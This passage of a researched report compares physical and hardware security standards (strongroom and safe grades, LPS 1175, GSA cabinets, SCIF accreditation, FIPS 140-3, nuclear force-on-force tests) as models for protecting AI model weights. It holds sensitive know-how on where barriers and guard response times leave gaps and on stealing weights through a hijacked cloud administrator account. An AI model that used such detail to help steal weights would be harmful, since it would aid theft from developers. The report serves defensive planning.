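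ECB tells laboratories to look for weaknesses where panels meet. They may test a narrow panel, a plain butt joint, the fewest welds or screws that the design allows, and the largest number of cable and ventilation tubes. They may also try to wedge out the panel that an installer would fit last. The grade then applies to rooms of any size built to the same design, as long as they meet the minimum dimensions in the drawings.

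Some grades rest on less direct evidence. The European Certification Body's *Anforderungen an Wertschutzräume in Massivbauart und/oder aus Modulbauweise* (2021), its German-language rules for strongrooms, covers Grades V to XIII. For concrete rooms, it sets minimum wall thicknesses from 400 mm at Grade V to 1,000 mm at Grade XIII and specifies the number of steel reinforcement layers. To save effort, laboratories usually attack walls of Grades VII and IX and extrapolate to the others where they can. A Grade XIII wall needs 4,500 RU, more than four times the score for Grade IX, but its grade may be extrapolated from attacks on these lower-grade walls.

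ECB also limits holes through the wall. A cable opening may have an area of at most 100 square millimeters, about the size of a round hole 11 mm across. An empty pipe may be up to 51 mm wide inside, but it must have two bends or internal baffles so that nobody can see or reach into the room. Pipes must be at least 200 mm apart. Any pipe outside these limits needs its own attack test.

Ventilation openings normally need one too. ECB can waive this requirement for an L-shaped duct with an internal area of no more than 200 square centimeters, narrowing to 100 where steel strips reinforce it. A room that needs more air can have several such ducts, at least a meter apart. The rules suit cash storage much better than a server room, because servers give off heat.

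Strongroom grades, unlike safe grades, also include no score for partial access, so the certificate doesn't show how soon an intruder could put an arm, a camera or a cable through the wall. A bank can accept this because its cash is mostly out of reach until someone climbs in, but the owner of a room where computers hold model weights might not.

The finished room also depends on the contractor. ECB allows the certificate holder to authorize another company to install it, including the concrete work. Since 2021, the builder has had to be traceable from the room's marking.

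### What insurers do with the grades

German and Austrian insurers have recommended sums for each grade, though individual insurers can change them. The following sums are from *Certificates Security Classes* (2025), a guide by the Austrian safe manufacturer Wertheim. "KB" means that the safe is also protected against core drills.

| Grade | Private home | Private home with alarm | Business | Business with alarm |
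|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | €65,000 | €130,000 | €20,000 | €40,000 |
| II | €100,000 | €200,000 | €50,000 | €100,000 |
| III | €200,000 | €400,000 | €100,000 | €200,000 |
| IV | €400,000 | €800,000 | €150,000 | €300,000 |
| IV KB | by agreement | by agreement | €250,000 | €500,000 |
| V | by agreement | by agreement | €250,000 | €500,000 |
| V KB | by agreement | by agreement | €375,000 | €750,000 |

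The sum doubles if the owner connects the safe directly to a certified intruder alarm. This fits the principle that delay counts only after detection, because without an alarm burglars may have a whole weekend to work on the door. VdS gives the same figures for private homes but excludes security cabinets, the lightest products. The recommended limits for cabinets are €5,000 and €30,000 with or without an alarm, perhaps because a cabinet would not hold long enough for anyone to respond.

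For businesses, the recommended sum for a Grade IV safe with tested core-drill protection is €100,000 higher than for a plain Grade IV safe, and the same as for a Grade V safe without that protection.

The way a safe is installed can reduce its insurance cover. Thieves can carry off a light safe and open it elsewhere, which makes the break-in time measured in the test irrelevant. EN 1143-1 therefore requires anchor holes in free-standing safes weighing less than 1,000 kg, and an anchor must withstand a pull of 50 or 100 kilonewtons, depending on the grade. The owner and the person who anchored the safe sign Wertheim's *Conformity declaration for the anchorage of safes* (2024), a form for the owner's insurer. The insurer can lower the safe's rating if they did not follow the manufacturer's instructions.

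The insured value of a given grade varies by country. *Frequently asked questions*, a page by the seller Certified Safes Ireland, lists Irish ratings from June 2020 for a Grade III safe of €50,000 in cash or €250,000 in jewelry. In Britain, the insurer NFU Mutual gives typical limits for Grade 0 of £6,000 in cash or £60,000 in valuables. The insured sum therefore depends on local practice and how easily thieves could use the contents, as well as the strength of the safe.

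German insurers have a direct interest in how well the tests work, since VdS belongs to their national association and they pay out almost half a billion euros a year for burglaries of private homes. VdS also offers expert opinions on old safes, strongrooms and doors, based on a visit or on plans and photographs. These opinions can confirm that the original protection is still in place, but they can't establish how well it would resist newer tools.

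An annex to the Department of Standards Malaysia's edition of the standard recommends a safe of Grade IV or V for documents classified as secret, and preferably a higher grade for top secret ones. Guarding model weights is more like protecting these documents than like insuring cash. However, a higher grade helps against a spy who opens the safe quietly mainly because it requires better locks.

### LPS 1175: tools and minutes kept apart

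A data center has few safes but many doors, walls and fences, which BRE Global rates under LPS 1175. The standard also covers shutters, roof lights, hatches, turnstiles and security cabinets. Safes and strongrooms come under other standards.

In a rating such as C5, the letter gives the tool kit and the number gives the minutes of delay. One person attacks with kits A to E, and two people use kits F to H. The delay can be 1, 3, 5, 10, 15 or 20 minutes, so there are 48 possible ratings. As a rough guide, BRE Global associates A and B with homes and low-risk businesses, C and D with ordinary commercial risks, E and F with high security, and G and H with extremely high security.

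Kit A contains items small enough to carry in a coat. It includes adhesive tape, fishing line, a glass cutter, hooks and a knife with a 125 mm blade, according to *LPS 1270 & 1175 Tool Categories*, a list from the supplier Architectural Armour. The lock and door manufacturer ASSA ABLOY says in its catalogue, the *Specification Manual*, that the higher kits add power tools.

BRE Global adopted the two-part rating in January 2019. Until then it used a single scale from 1 to 8, on which higher ratings generally meant both better tools and a longer attack. As Security Magazine's *The Thinking Behind Recent Changes in LPS 1175* explains, a buyer who wanted five minutes of resistance had to order a product rated 3, even if an attack with kit C was unlikely. For reading older specifications, ratings 1 to 8 correspond respectively to A1, B3, C5, D10, E10, F10, G10 and H20.

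An LPS 1175 rating is more convenient than a score in RU for planning a guard force. If guards need eight minutes to arrive and the expected attackers are a pair with kit F, the planner can look for barriers that add up to at least eight minutes at F or above. EN 1143-1 is more useful when nobody knows which tools a burglar will bring, because laboratories look for the worst case across all permitted tools. But its single score doesn't distinguish quiet attacks from noisy ones, which can differ greatly.

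The rating applies only when the product is locked. If an electric lock releases when the power fails, BRE Global treats the door as merely latched and gives it no credit for resisting intruders, since someone could cut the power and walk in. The tests for fences do not cover climbing over or tunneling under. Another barrier behind a product does not improve its rating.

Data centers can use LPS 1175 for individual products, such as a fence, a door to a server hall or a locked equipment cabinet. BRE Global certifies components and enclosures, so installing C5 doors does not make a data center a C5 site. The number of operators that require LPS 1175 is not publicly known, and no data center company is among the organizations that helped prepare the standard.

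## US government containers and secure rooms for classified material

The commercial schemes grade products and mostly leave the finished building to installers. The US government approves cabinets and vault doors that resist timed attacks, much as UL does for safes, and it separately approves each finished room that holds its most sensitive intelligence. A cabinet for classified papers is rated with two or three resistance times, but the signed letter approving a room doesn't have to include any.

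### Three times for one cabinet

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys supplies for federal agencies, issues the specifications for cabinets that hold classified papers. They distinguish three kinds of break-in. Forced entry leaves obvious damage, covert entry leaves traces that only an inspection would find, and surreptitious entry leaves no detectable trace. The DoD Lock Program's *Security Filing Cabinets*, a page by the Navy-run office that advises the US military on locks and safes, gives these times:

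| Class | Surreptitious entry | Covert entry | Forced entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 man-hours | 30 man-minutes | 10 man-minutes |
| 6 | 20 man-hours | 30 man-minutes | No requirement |

The rated resistance times are halved when two attackers work together. A Class 5 cabinet should therefore keep out a pair for five minutes if they don't mind leaving obvious damage, fifteen minutes if the damage must escape a casual glance, and ten hours if they must leave no trace.

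GSA approves the designs that pass testing, and a federal list shows which manufacturers make them. The government writes the standard, certifies the product and buys it. Buyers see GSA's label, but the DoD Lock Program does not name the laboratory that tests samples by attacking them.

Agencies and contractors must order approved containers and vault doors through GSA's supply service, which can be slow. The Information Security Oversight Office's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026) include a complaint from a contractor that had a proven need for a new container but had spent more than a year trying to get the account code needed to order one. An AI developer with no classified work would probably have even more difficulty.

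### Why information needs more than one time

A forced-entry time like UL's is not enough for classified papers, because a theft that goes unnoticed can do more harm than an obvious one. A spy who photographs a code book and relocks the drawer can read messages for as long as the owner keeps using the code. If the owner finds the drawer broken open, they can change the code the same day. The longest time in the table is therefore for a break-in that nobody would notice, and Class 6 has no forced-entry time.

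The permitted contents of each class fit this reasoning. GSA approves Class 6 cabinets only for classified information (*Class 6 Filing Cabinets*). It also approves Class 5 cabinets for controlled drugs, money and precious metals, which a thief would want to carry away (*Class 5 Filing Cabinets*). The extra strength adds weight. A two-drawer Class 5 cabinet has a shipping weight of about 680 pounds, compared with 275 pounds for a slightly narrower Class 6 cabinet.

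Containers with the same class number can have different entry-resistance requirements. Under GSA's *Cabinet, Security, Weapons Storage* (2007), a Class 5 weapons cabinet must resist forced entry for ten man-minutes, but it has no required resistance time for covert or surreptitious entry, since someone stealing rifles does not need to hide the theft.

Stolen model weights remain useful to the thief after the theft is discovered, unlike a stolen code book, whose codes can be replaced. Even a noisy five-minute raid might give the thief everything in the container. A container for weights would therefore need to resist forced entry for a long time, as well as covert and surreptitious entry.

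GSA's specification for cabinets that hold computers, *Cabinet, Security, Information Processing System Storage, Class 5*, requires the same three resistance times as the Class 5 filing cabinet. This is a closer precedent for a server rack than any bank safe, though ten man-minutes of resistance would do little to delay a team trying to steal the drives.

### From security plan to signed letter

US agencies keep their most restricted intelligence, called sensitive compartmented information, in a Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility (SCIF), which may be one room or a whole building. The governing directive is ICD 705, *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), in which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) set uniform requirements so that one agency could use another's rooms. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications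 for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021) gives the construction details.

American private companies have over ten thousand secure areas, including some for less sensitive material, according to *Modernizing the Secure Area* (Fisher 2026), which describes them as ordinary offices and laboratories with odd locks and heavy doors.

Before hiring a builder, a company needs a sponsoring government agency, whose accrediting official follows the project to the end. The company's site security manager writes a construction security plan, which covers the neighbors, the workers, the building materials and the handling of the drawings. The official must approve the plan before the company awards a construction contract, and must approve the final design before work begins. *Concept to Clearance* (Brown, Ramirez and Bonham, 2026), a presentation by architects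 of secure rooms, advises clients to have contractors "build to the drawings" rather than to ICD 705. A builder told to follow the directive would have to interpret it.

During construction, the main concern is that a worker will hide a listening device in a wall, which laboratory attack tests on sample panels would not detect. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center prefers American firms using American citizens, though it also accepts permanent residents. The site manager can add identity checks, random searches and vehicle inspections. Construction surveillance technicians watch the workers if the accrediting official asks for them. Abroad, these technicians hold Top Secret clearances and have training in the building trades. In the most dangerous countries, they start watching as soon as work begins on the public areas next to the future SCIF, and only Americans with Top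 Secret clearances may close up the walls.

The standard wall is fairly light, with three layers of five-eighths-inch wallboard on metal or wooden studs, insulation between the studs, staggered seams, and acoustic sealant at the top and bottom. It is mainly meant to stop sound. Slides by the Society of American Military Engineers (SAME) give a typical requirement of 45 or 50 on the sound transmission scale, which measures how much speech a wall blocks. Doors and ducts must meet the acoustic requirements too. An agency can exempt a door if nobody will discuss secrets in the room, so a server hall might qualify.

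Every door has an alarm, and so does every window within 18 feet of the ground. A duct with an opening larger than 96 square inches needs steel bars or a grille, unless it is less than six inches across in one direction. UL 608 also uses 96 square inches as its test for an entry into a vault.

Before signing the accreditation letter, the accrediting official or a deputy inspects the room. Under ODNI's *Standards for the Accreditation and Reciprocal Use of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2016), the official also reviews the building checklists, operating procedures, emergency plan and construction security plan, and can order a sweep for hidden listening devices. The letter identifies the room, gives the date the approval takes effect, and states that the room meets the physical, technical and TEMPEST standards. It also states how staff may store material there and whether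 they may discuss secrets. According to SAME, classified networks need their own approval afterward, sometimes from a different official, so the letter does not show that the computers in the room are secure.

### Waivers, expiry and re-inspection

A builder who cannot follow a rule may propose another method, and the accrediting official can accept it if it protects at least as well. However, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center allows no untested substitute for some parts. The combination lock is one of them, because the government chose it based on its test results. Accreditation of a SCIF therefore depends partly on product testing, since the lock must have passed a test even if the walls are ordinary.

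Under ICD 705, a SCIF needs a waiver from the head of the agency or a deputy if it falls short of the standard or exceeds it. The rule covers rooms that exceed the standard because the directive is meant to let agencies rely on each other's rooms, and none would trust the others' rooms if each agency added its own requirements. ODNI requires every intelligence agency to accept a SCIF that another has accredited, but only if the room has no waivers.

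Agencies must re-evaluate each SCIF at least every five years. If the owner makes major changes, or if the threat or the sensitivity of the work changes, the room must meet the current standard before an official can accredit it again. Adamo Security's *What’s different in ICS 705-02, released in early 2022*, a supplier's summary, reports that a March 2022 revision added an expiration date to accreditations "when applicable". Once that date passes, the owner needs a new accreditation letter.

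### How officials approve TEMPEST protection

A government specialist, the Certified TEMPEST Technical Authority, decides what each SCIF needs to keep its equipment's signals from reaching an eavesdropper. The SCIF does not receive a TEMPEST grade. The site security manager fills in a TEMPEST checklist and sends it to the accrediting official, who often passes it to the specialist for review.

The specialist considers the location as well as the equipment, relying partly on the National Security Agency's classified list of threats. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center tells planners to find out who else occupies the building and neighboring buildings, and warns that a hostile country's embassy nearby may call for extra measures. If the room's signals would be too strong at the edge of the area its owner can inspect, the specialist can order shielding. Common measures include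 foil in the walls, filters on power lines, and non-conducting sections in metal pipes to keep the pipes from carrying signals out.

Two identical data halls could therefore face different TEMPEST requirements, and the reasons might be secret. This works for an intelligence agency, which employs people with access to the threat list, but it would work less well for a public certificate because customers could not tell how much protection an approved hall had.

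Contractors also doubt that the decisions will stay based on actual risk. According to the committee's March 2026 minutes, Christopher Stolkey, an industry member, warned that a new government tool for assessing TEMPEST risk tended to rate every case as high. Companies would spend heavily on rebuilding rooms that might not need it. The minutes record the industry's view but include no examples of the ratings, so the size of the problem is unclear.

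### Five minutes or fifteen

The strength of the wall and the time allowed for guards depend on how staff leave the material when they go home. In closed storage they lock it in GSA-approved containers. In open storage it stays out in the room. The rules for SCIFs in the United States are:

| Storage | Wall | Guards must arrive within |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | Standard wallboard | 15 minutes |
| Open, with security in depth | Standard wallboard | 15 minutes |
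| Open, without security in depth | Wallboard with steel mesh or half-inch plywood | 5 minutes |

Security in depth means having outer layers of protection that raise the chance of detecting intruders before they reach the room. Response time is measured from when the alarm sounds.

These times do not always meet the condition that the remaining delay be at least as long as the guards' response. In closed storage, a wallboard wall has no rated delay, a Class 5 cabinet would delay two intruders for five minutes, and a Class 6 cabinet has no rated delay either. Two people who knew which drawer they wanted could leave well before guards arrived at the fifteenth minute. The government seems to accept this because such a raid is rare and the owner would know about it at once. The arrangement works much better against a quiet intruder, who needs hours at the cabinet after setting off the alarm.

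Open storage without security in depth comes closer to matching the walls' delay to the response time. For many sites abroad, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center treats the mesh and plywood walls as giving five minutes of protection against forced entry. That is long enough to cover a five-minute response if a sensor trips when the attack on the wall begins.

Security in depth can triple the permitted response time and let the builder leave out the mesh. An accrediting official may accept a guarded military base, a building with controlled entrances, a ring of alarmed offices around the SCIF, or a fenced compound with a controlled gate. Because these differ so much, relying on security in depth depends heavily on the official's judgment. A base has its own guards, but a plain fence gives no warning when someone cuts it at the back.

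The rules are strictest at foreign sites in the most dangerous category, where agencies should avoid open storage. If they need it, they must keep the material in an approved vault, such as a modular vault of at least Class M. Guards must be able to arrive within five minutes, and Americans with clearances must be in the building around the clock. If Class M has the same meaning as in UL 608, the vault would withstand fifteen minutes of tool time, ten more than the guards have to arrive. The vault can instead be built of reinforced concrete, with walls, floor and ceiling eight inches thick.

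If an AI developer followed these rules, as the draft SL5 standard proposes, a data center with staff on every shift might count as a "continuous operation" facility instead of open storage. In the United States, a continuous operation SCIF may use the standard wallboard wall, presumably because the people inside would notice someone breaking in. They are less certain to notice in a large, noisy hall where a few technicians look after thousands of machines.

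### A revision without a deadline

The government is partway through revising these rules. According to Brown and colleagues, an ODNI memo of January 15, 2025 ended permission to re-accredit secure rooms (SCIFs) under older standards. Agencies and contractors had until the end of 2025 to identify what each SCIF needed and until the end of 2028 to finish the work. Fisher attributes the change to China and Russia's improved ability since 2010 to intercept electronic signals and bypass security systems.

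The requirement for upgrade plans lasted less than a year and a half. A memo of May 4, 2026 withdrew it, according to *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission* (2026) by the property firm Cushman & Wakefield. Individual agencies and programs now decide when their contractors must upgrade, with no common deadline. The 2021 technical specification, version 1.5.1, remains in force until a new version replaces it. Fisher's article, published two months after the withdrawal, still gives 2028 as the deadline.

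Published accounts also disagree about what has changed. In *Leasing SCIF Space*, a law firm's advice to landlords, Stolley (2025) describes a new ICD 705 that requires radio shielding in the walls, ceilings and doors of every SCIF, and expects many existing rooms to need a complete rebuild. The 2021 specification instead leaves the decision about shielding to the TEMPEST specialist. Stolley may have been describing requirements the government had planned but not yet issued. At the March 2026 meeting, Stolkey told the committee to expect a new version of the physical and technical standard in the first quarter.

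Nobody seems to know what full compliance with ICD 705 would cost. *Senate Report 119-51* describes a provision that would require the Director of National Intelligence to estimate the federal government's cost of bringing all of the intelligence agencies' SCIFs up to that standard, so some of them probably do not meet it yet.

Stolkey put the wait for accreditation under these rules at 12 to 18 months. AI companies would need to plan for that delay, which is long for an industry that replaces its hardware so often.

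### Compliance is not measured resistance

An inspector can confirm that a wall has the right layers, but not how long it would resist a break-in. Even the five-minute figure for mesh and plywood is hard to interpret, because the National Counterintelligence and Security Center doesn't specify the tools, team size or pass mark. Half an inch of plywood might take much less than five minutes to get through with a battery-powered saw, and longer with only a screwdriver. An LPS 1175 rating of C5 also means five minutes, but against one attacker with a known set of tools.

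The accreditation letter has the same limitation. It distinguishes open from closed storage, but two rooms with identical letters could delay an intruder for very different lengths of time. One might be behind a wallboard partition on a guarded base and the other behind an existing concrete wall, since the rules let builders reuse brick or concrete.

An advantage of the government's method is that the official judges the whole site. A thick wall helps little if the guards are an hour away, and a light one may be enough inside a building full of cleared staff. Accrediting officials are supposed to weigh the likely attacker, the weak points, the probability of an attack and the damage it would do, then choose the walls, alarms and guards accordingly. They also deal with dangers that no test against break-in tools covers, such as a listening device in the plaster, a neighbor with an antenna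 or a visitor who reads a screen. A product certificate cannot replace this assessment, and the center warns that prefabricated rooms which manufacturers advertise as built to SCIF standards may still fail accreditation.

This is a good answer where espionage is the main concern, because a spy who wants to stay hidden has to get past all of these measures, not only the wall. It is less convincing for a quick raid, because the official knows the guards' response time but often doesn't know how long the barrier would delay an intruder. A mock attack might supply the missing figure, but ODNI's accreditation steps do not include one.

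The answer also assumes that agencies assess the whole site. AFCEA, an association for military communications and intelligence professionals, argues that when agencies neglect the risk assessment in ICD 705, they approve upgrades without checking whether the threat justifies the expense. If so, agencies can fail both to measure resistance and to judge the site carefully.

Much therefore depends on who makes the judgment. An accrediting official has a strong reason to be careful, because a leak would harm the official's own agency, but that agency may also want the room open quickly. For less sensitive classified material, contractors have been able to approve their own open storage areas since January 2026, according to Stolkey, if they follow the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency's procedures. In ANSI's terms, this self-approval is closer to a manufacturer's declaration than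 to a certificate.

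## Tamper-resistance levels for cryptographic hardware (FIPS 140-3)

FIPS 140-3 is a US government standard for cryptographic modules, the devices or programs that encrypt data and hold the keys. It has four levels of physical protection, and vendors already certify encrypting drives, routers and other data center equipment under it. Its scope is much narrower than that of secure room accreditation, in which an official judges a whole site, often without knowing how long its walls would withstand a break-in.

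NIST and its Canadian counterpart announced the certification program in 1995. Until then, according to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2024), each government office had to assess encryption products for itself. US federal agencies must now use certified ("validated") modules wherever sensitive information needs encryption, and NIST treats data encrypted by any other module as unencrypted. This requirement gives vendors a strong reason to pay for testing, as insurers' discounts did for safe makers in the 1920s.

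### What each level requires

The requirements come from an international standard that covers 11 areas, including physical security, software and how operators log in. The physical requirements below come from an overview by the testing laboratory atsec (2019) and from the chipmaker AMD's guide, *Physical Security*. Each level adds requirements to those of the level before it.

| Level | Physical protection |
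|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade components |
| 2 | Opaque cover or enclosure that shows evidence of tampering |
| 3 | Strong enclosure or coating; detection and response when someone opens a cover or door; protection against probing through openings; individually numbered seals; protection against abnormal conditions, or testing under them |
| 4 | Detection and response over the whole enclosure; built-in protection against abnormal conditions and deliberately induced faults |

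A Level 1 device has no special defense against someone who can reach it, so its owner has to rely on the security of the room. A Level 2 device is designed to show signs of covert entry, but an inspector may not find them until weeks after the intruder has copied the keys.

At Level 3, the module must immediately erase any unprotected keys and other secrets when someone opens a cover. Level 4 extends this protection to the entire enclosure, so an intruder cannot avoid the sensors by going in through the side.

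An attacker may push a chip outside its normal operating range in the hope that its defenses fail. Encryption Consulting, a security consultancy, gives temperature and voltage changes as examples. A Level 3 manufacturer can either build in protection against abnormal conditions or have the laboratory show that they do not compromise the module. Level 4 requires built-in protection.

A FIPS 140-3 level indicates only which defenses a device has. Unlike a UL or BRE Global grade, it does not include a resistance time. For each requirement, the test standard lists the statements that must be true of the module, the evidence the vendor must supply, and the checks the tester must make.

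Site planners therefore cannot count a Level 3 module toward their total delay time. They may not need to, because the module's erasure circuit responds to an intrusion in place of the guards. Erasure is a workable defense because the owner of a key, or of model weights, can keep another copy elsewhere.

Key erasure helps much less against sabotage, because an intruder who wants to stop a training run can trigger it deliberately. If the module holds the only copy of a key, erasing it also makes the data encrypted with that key unrecoverable. RAND's highest security level, SL5, makes recovery harder by ruling out any system for retrieving lost keys.

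A module's overall level can also differ from its physical security level, so buyers concerned about physical tampering need to check the physical level. For example, Apple has a key store under review with "SL2/PHY3" in its name, which appears to mean Level 2 overall and Level 3 for physical security.

### From the laboratory to the certificate

The vendor hires an accredited private laboratory and gives it the module and its documents. The laboratory may also test at the vendor's own site. If the laboratory finds that the module does not conform, the vendor must correct the fault and resubmit the module.

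The laboratory sends its report to NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, with a signed letter recommending validation. NIST's *Modules In Process* describes the review that follows. NIST collects a fee and may make a quick check of the report before reviewers examine it in full. The reviewers send comments to the laboratory, which answers them, sometimes after more testing. Once both sides have settled every comment, they make a final check and NIST publishes the certificate.

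Government reviewers work from the laboratory's evidence and do not normally attack the device themselves. Their review is still a check that someone buying a safe may not get, because the vendor pays the laboratory but the government issues the certificate. NIST also helps assess the laboratories, and a laboratory that submits poor reports can lose its accreditation.

Each certificate applies to one version of a module. Under NIST's *FIPS 140-3 CMVP Management Manual* (2025), a vendor that changes less than 30 percent of the security features can submit an update, which joins the same queue as new modules. A bigger change needs a full submission. There are separate routes, which NIST expects to be faster, for changing the enclosure, selling the module under a new brand and fixing a published vulnerability. These rules are stricter than the rule for safes, where UL decides whether a design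 change requires a new sample.

### How long certification takes

Government review of FIPS 140-3 modules was very slow for several years. NIST began accepting modules in 2022, and only 19 had finished review by February 2024, according to *Resolution on the CMVP’s FIPS 140 Queue* by Corsec, a certification consultancy. NIST then allowed provisional validation for modules submitted before January 1, 2024.

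Estimates of the usual delay vary. ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs*, an undated market study from before September 2026, reports a wait of almost two years before review started. It estimates that the whole process takes 18 to 30 months and costs more than $200,000, including laboratory and consulting fees. Encryption Consulting estimates 12 to 18 months from submission to certificate.

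The queue now looks much shorter. NIST's *Modules In Process List* (2026) included 181 modules on November 26, 173 of them named. Only 13 of the named modules were waiting for a reviewer to start, and nine of those had reached that stage since October 28. The other four, all encrypting drives from SK hynix, had been there since 2025, and the list does not include a reason. About 50 modules were waiting for the laboratory to answer comments, so much of the remaining delay is outside the government's control.

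One recent case was fairly quick. Archer (2026) reports in *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP* that a software module from the vendor SafeLogic entered the CMVP queue on May 19, 2026. By November 18, the reviewers had sent comments and the laboratory had replied. A tamper-resistant device might take longer.

The list shows only when each module entered its current stage, so it can't be used to calculate an average time for the whole process. It also leaves out the time spent in the laboratory. NIST is trying to automate part of the work, and NCCoE's *New Publication* announced a draft guide to submitting test evidence in a standard form, open for comment until June 1, 2026.

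### When a flaw appears after certification

If someone reports a flaw in a certified module, NIST, the Canadian center and the laboratory investigate. NIST can revoke the validation, and federal agencies must then stop using the module.

NIST can also move a certificate to its Historical List. *The CMVP Historical Validation List Is Here with a Vengeance* (Potter, 2017) explains that agencies should not buy a listed module for new systems, but can keep using one they already have after weighing the risk. A module can be listed even if no one has found a fault in it. For example, NIST scheduled all certificates under the previous standard, FIPS 140-2, to move to the list after September 21, 2026.

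A certificate covers only the tested version of a module, so an agency may have to choose between a certified module with a known flaw and a repaired one that is not yet certified. The special route for vulnerabilities should shorten the wait for certification but does not remove it. Private AI developers can install the repair at once, unless a contract or a future site standard requires certified versions. Such a standard would need to allow for urgent repairs.

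### Keys can stay sealed, but weights cannot

The modules most useful to an AI developer are hardware security modules (HSMs), sealed devices that store and use cryptographic keys. NIST's November queue included HSMs from Amazon Web Services, IBM and Thales. Certified modules can also protect data in transit, and the draft SL5 standard requires certified network encryptors.

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, describes how a key management system, which may use a hardware security module (HSM), can protect stored weights. The developer encrypts the weights with a data key, then encrypts the data key with a second key that stays in the key management system. Someone who steals the disk gets only the encrypted weights and an encrypted key.

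When a server needs the model, it sends the key management system signed proof of the software it is running, along with a temporary public key. The system checks the proof, decrypts the data key and sends it back in a form that only this server can read. The server can then decrypt the weights.

This protects the second key well, but an intruder may not need to steal it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of an attacker who takes over a developer's cloud administrator account, changes the rules on who may request decryption, and has the key management system decrypt the weights. This attack could succeed without damaging the HSM's casing or invalidating its Level 3 certificate.

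An HSM's certificate is good evidence that the key is protected, but almost no evidence that the weights are protected during use. Even a perfectly secure HSM does not protect them then, because accelerators hold them unencrypted in memory. Homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on data without decrypting it, might one day change this, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider it too immature for the scale and speed that AI models need.

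### Confidential computing and its physical limits

Confidential computing is meant to protect data during use. The processor sets aside an isolated area, called a trusted execution environment, whose memory even the operating system cannot read. It also turns off debugging tools that could reveal what happens inside. The hardware then signs a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the code running there. A key management system can check this statement before releasing a key.

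Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs) notes that the weights are still unencrypted inside the isolated area. Protecting them therefore depends on keeping everyone else out, including the company that owns the computer.

AI accelerators complicate this because they are separate from the main processor. Some, such as NVIDIA's H100, can create their own isolated environment and receive encrypted weights. Designers can extend the main processor's environment to include other accelerators, but the weights then travel unencrypted between the two chips. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this approach is not fully secure.

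The paper's design treats each accelerator as a single device and does not cover the security of the fast links between accelerators. It also deals only with running a finished model. A training cluster spreads a model across many chips that constantly exchange data, so its designers would have to solve additional problems that the paper does not address.

Confidential computing protects better against people who control the software, such as a hacker or a dishonest cloud administrator, than against someone with physical access to the machine. RAND requires protection against physical attacks starting at SL4, its second-highest security level, and noted in 2024 that accelerators with confidential computing did not provide it. In 2025 academic researchers showed that people with physical access could defeat confidential computing on widely used server processors. Intel and AMD replied that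 such attacks were outside the scope of their designs.

This exclusion is reasonable for many cloud customers, who mainly fear remote attackers and trust the provider to guard the building. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, aims only to make attacks uneconomic or otherwise not viable. But a state that wants a leading AI model may spend far more than an ordinary thief. A data center that relies on confidential computing therefore still needs strong walls, guards and checks on anyone who handles the servers.

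Attestation can prove which code is running, but not that the machine is in a guarded hall or that nobody has opened its case. Tamper detection of the kind FIPS 140-3 requires at Level 3 could supply some of that evidence.

### RAND's proposal for a sealed AI device

For SL5, RAND suggested combining the two approaches in "HSM-like devices" for AI, which would hold the weights as well as the keys. The device could run or fine-tune the model, but its hardware would prevent it from sending out the weights. RAND expected developers to use such devices for all models in service, including those that customers run on their own premises.

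Training would probably still take place on a network with no outside connections. A developer would load the finished model into the sealed device there, and no other device storing the weights could leave. RAND thought this would be far more robust than its other proposals because no person or group could extract the weights through the permitted operations. Someone could still misuse the model through those operations.

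RAND asked for an enclosure that meets "FIPS 140-3 Security Level 6", but the standard has only four levels, so no laboratory could test the requirement as written. RAND may have meant something stronger than Level 4, since it added that meeting the standard might not be enough and advised developers to consult national security agencies.

In 2024 RAND knew of no such device. It did not resolve how the devices would share weights during training, how a developer would copy a model to more of them, or how to stop an attacker from reconstructing the weights from many permitted requests. Published progress since then has mainly been in design. Pattern Labs and Anthropic set out how an isolated environment could receive and use encrypted weights, and the draft SL5 standard proposes a separate component in each accelerator to guard its keys. No module named in NIST's November 2026 queue is identified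 as an AI accelerator, though eight entries were private and the queue excludes modules that already have certificates.

A sealed accelerator would be harder to build than an HSM. It gives off much more heat and needs fast connections to many other accelerators, so its enclosure would need openings for cooling and cables. False alarms would also be more disruptive, because a cooling fault that made one device erase its keys could halt a training run across thousands of chips. The developer could restart from a checkpoint, but would want to know the false-alarm rate before installing the devices throughout a cluster, and a FIPS 140-3 certificate does not include one.

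## Mock assaults on nuclear sites

Every few years, mock attackers armed with laser-equipped weapons try to fight their way into each American nuclear power plant while its guards try to stop them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, calls this a force-on-force exercise. It is the strongest precedent for testing a whole operating site, because it tests the site's own guards, fences and alarms together. UL and the European laboratories attack one product at a time, and an official can accredit a SCIF without anyone trying to break in.

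### The attacker a plant must defeat

The NRC's design basis threat defines in advance the characteristics, equipment, methods and tactics of the attackers a site must be able to defeat. Power plants must defend against sabotage that could release radiation, a threat that has been in the regulations since 1979 (NRC, 2025). Two fuel factories, in Virginia and Tennessee, must also defend against the theft of nuclear material.

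The NRC bases the threat on the tactics of terrorist groups and keeps the details secret. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* reports that a 2007 revision ordered by Congress assumed that attackers could work in several teams and enter at several points. Secrecy is sensible because attackers who knew the limit could plan to exceed it. But it also prevents outsiders from judging whether the threat is severe enough, whereas anyone can look up the tools used in testing for an LPS 1175 rating.

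The NRC leaves defense against some attacks to the government. Lyman (2026), in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*, an essay for the Union of Concerned Scientists, says the agency never required plants to defend against jets or drones. A power company has no practical way to stop a hijacked airliner. After the September 11 attacks, two campaigners asked the NRC's chairman to have the Pentagon put anti-aircraft weapons at the plants, a step only the government could take. The case for relying on the government is weaker for small drones, which are cheap and easy to obtain.

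The NRC had long interpreted its rules to mean that plant owners could not count on help from the police against attacks within the design basis threat, so plants keep their own armed guards.

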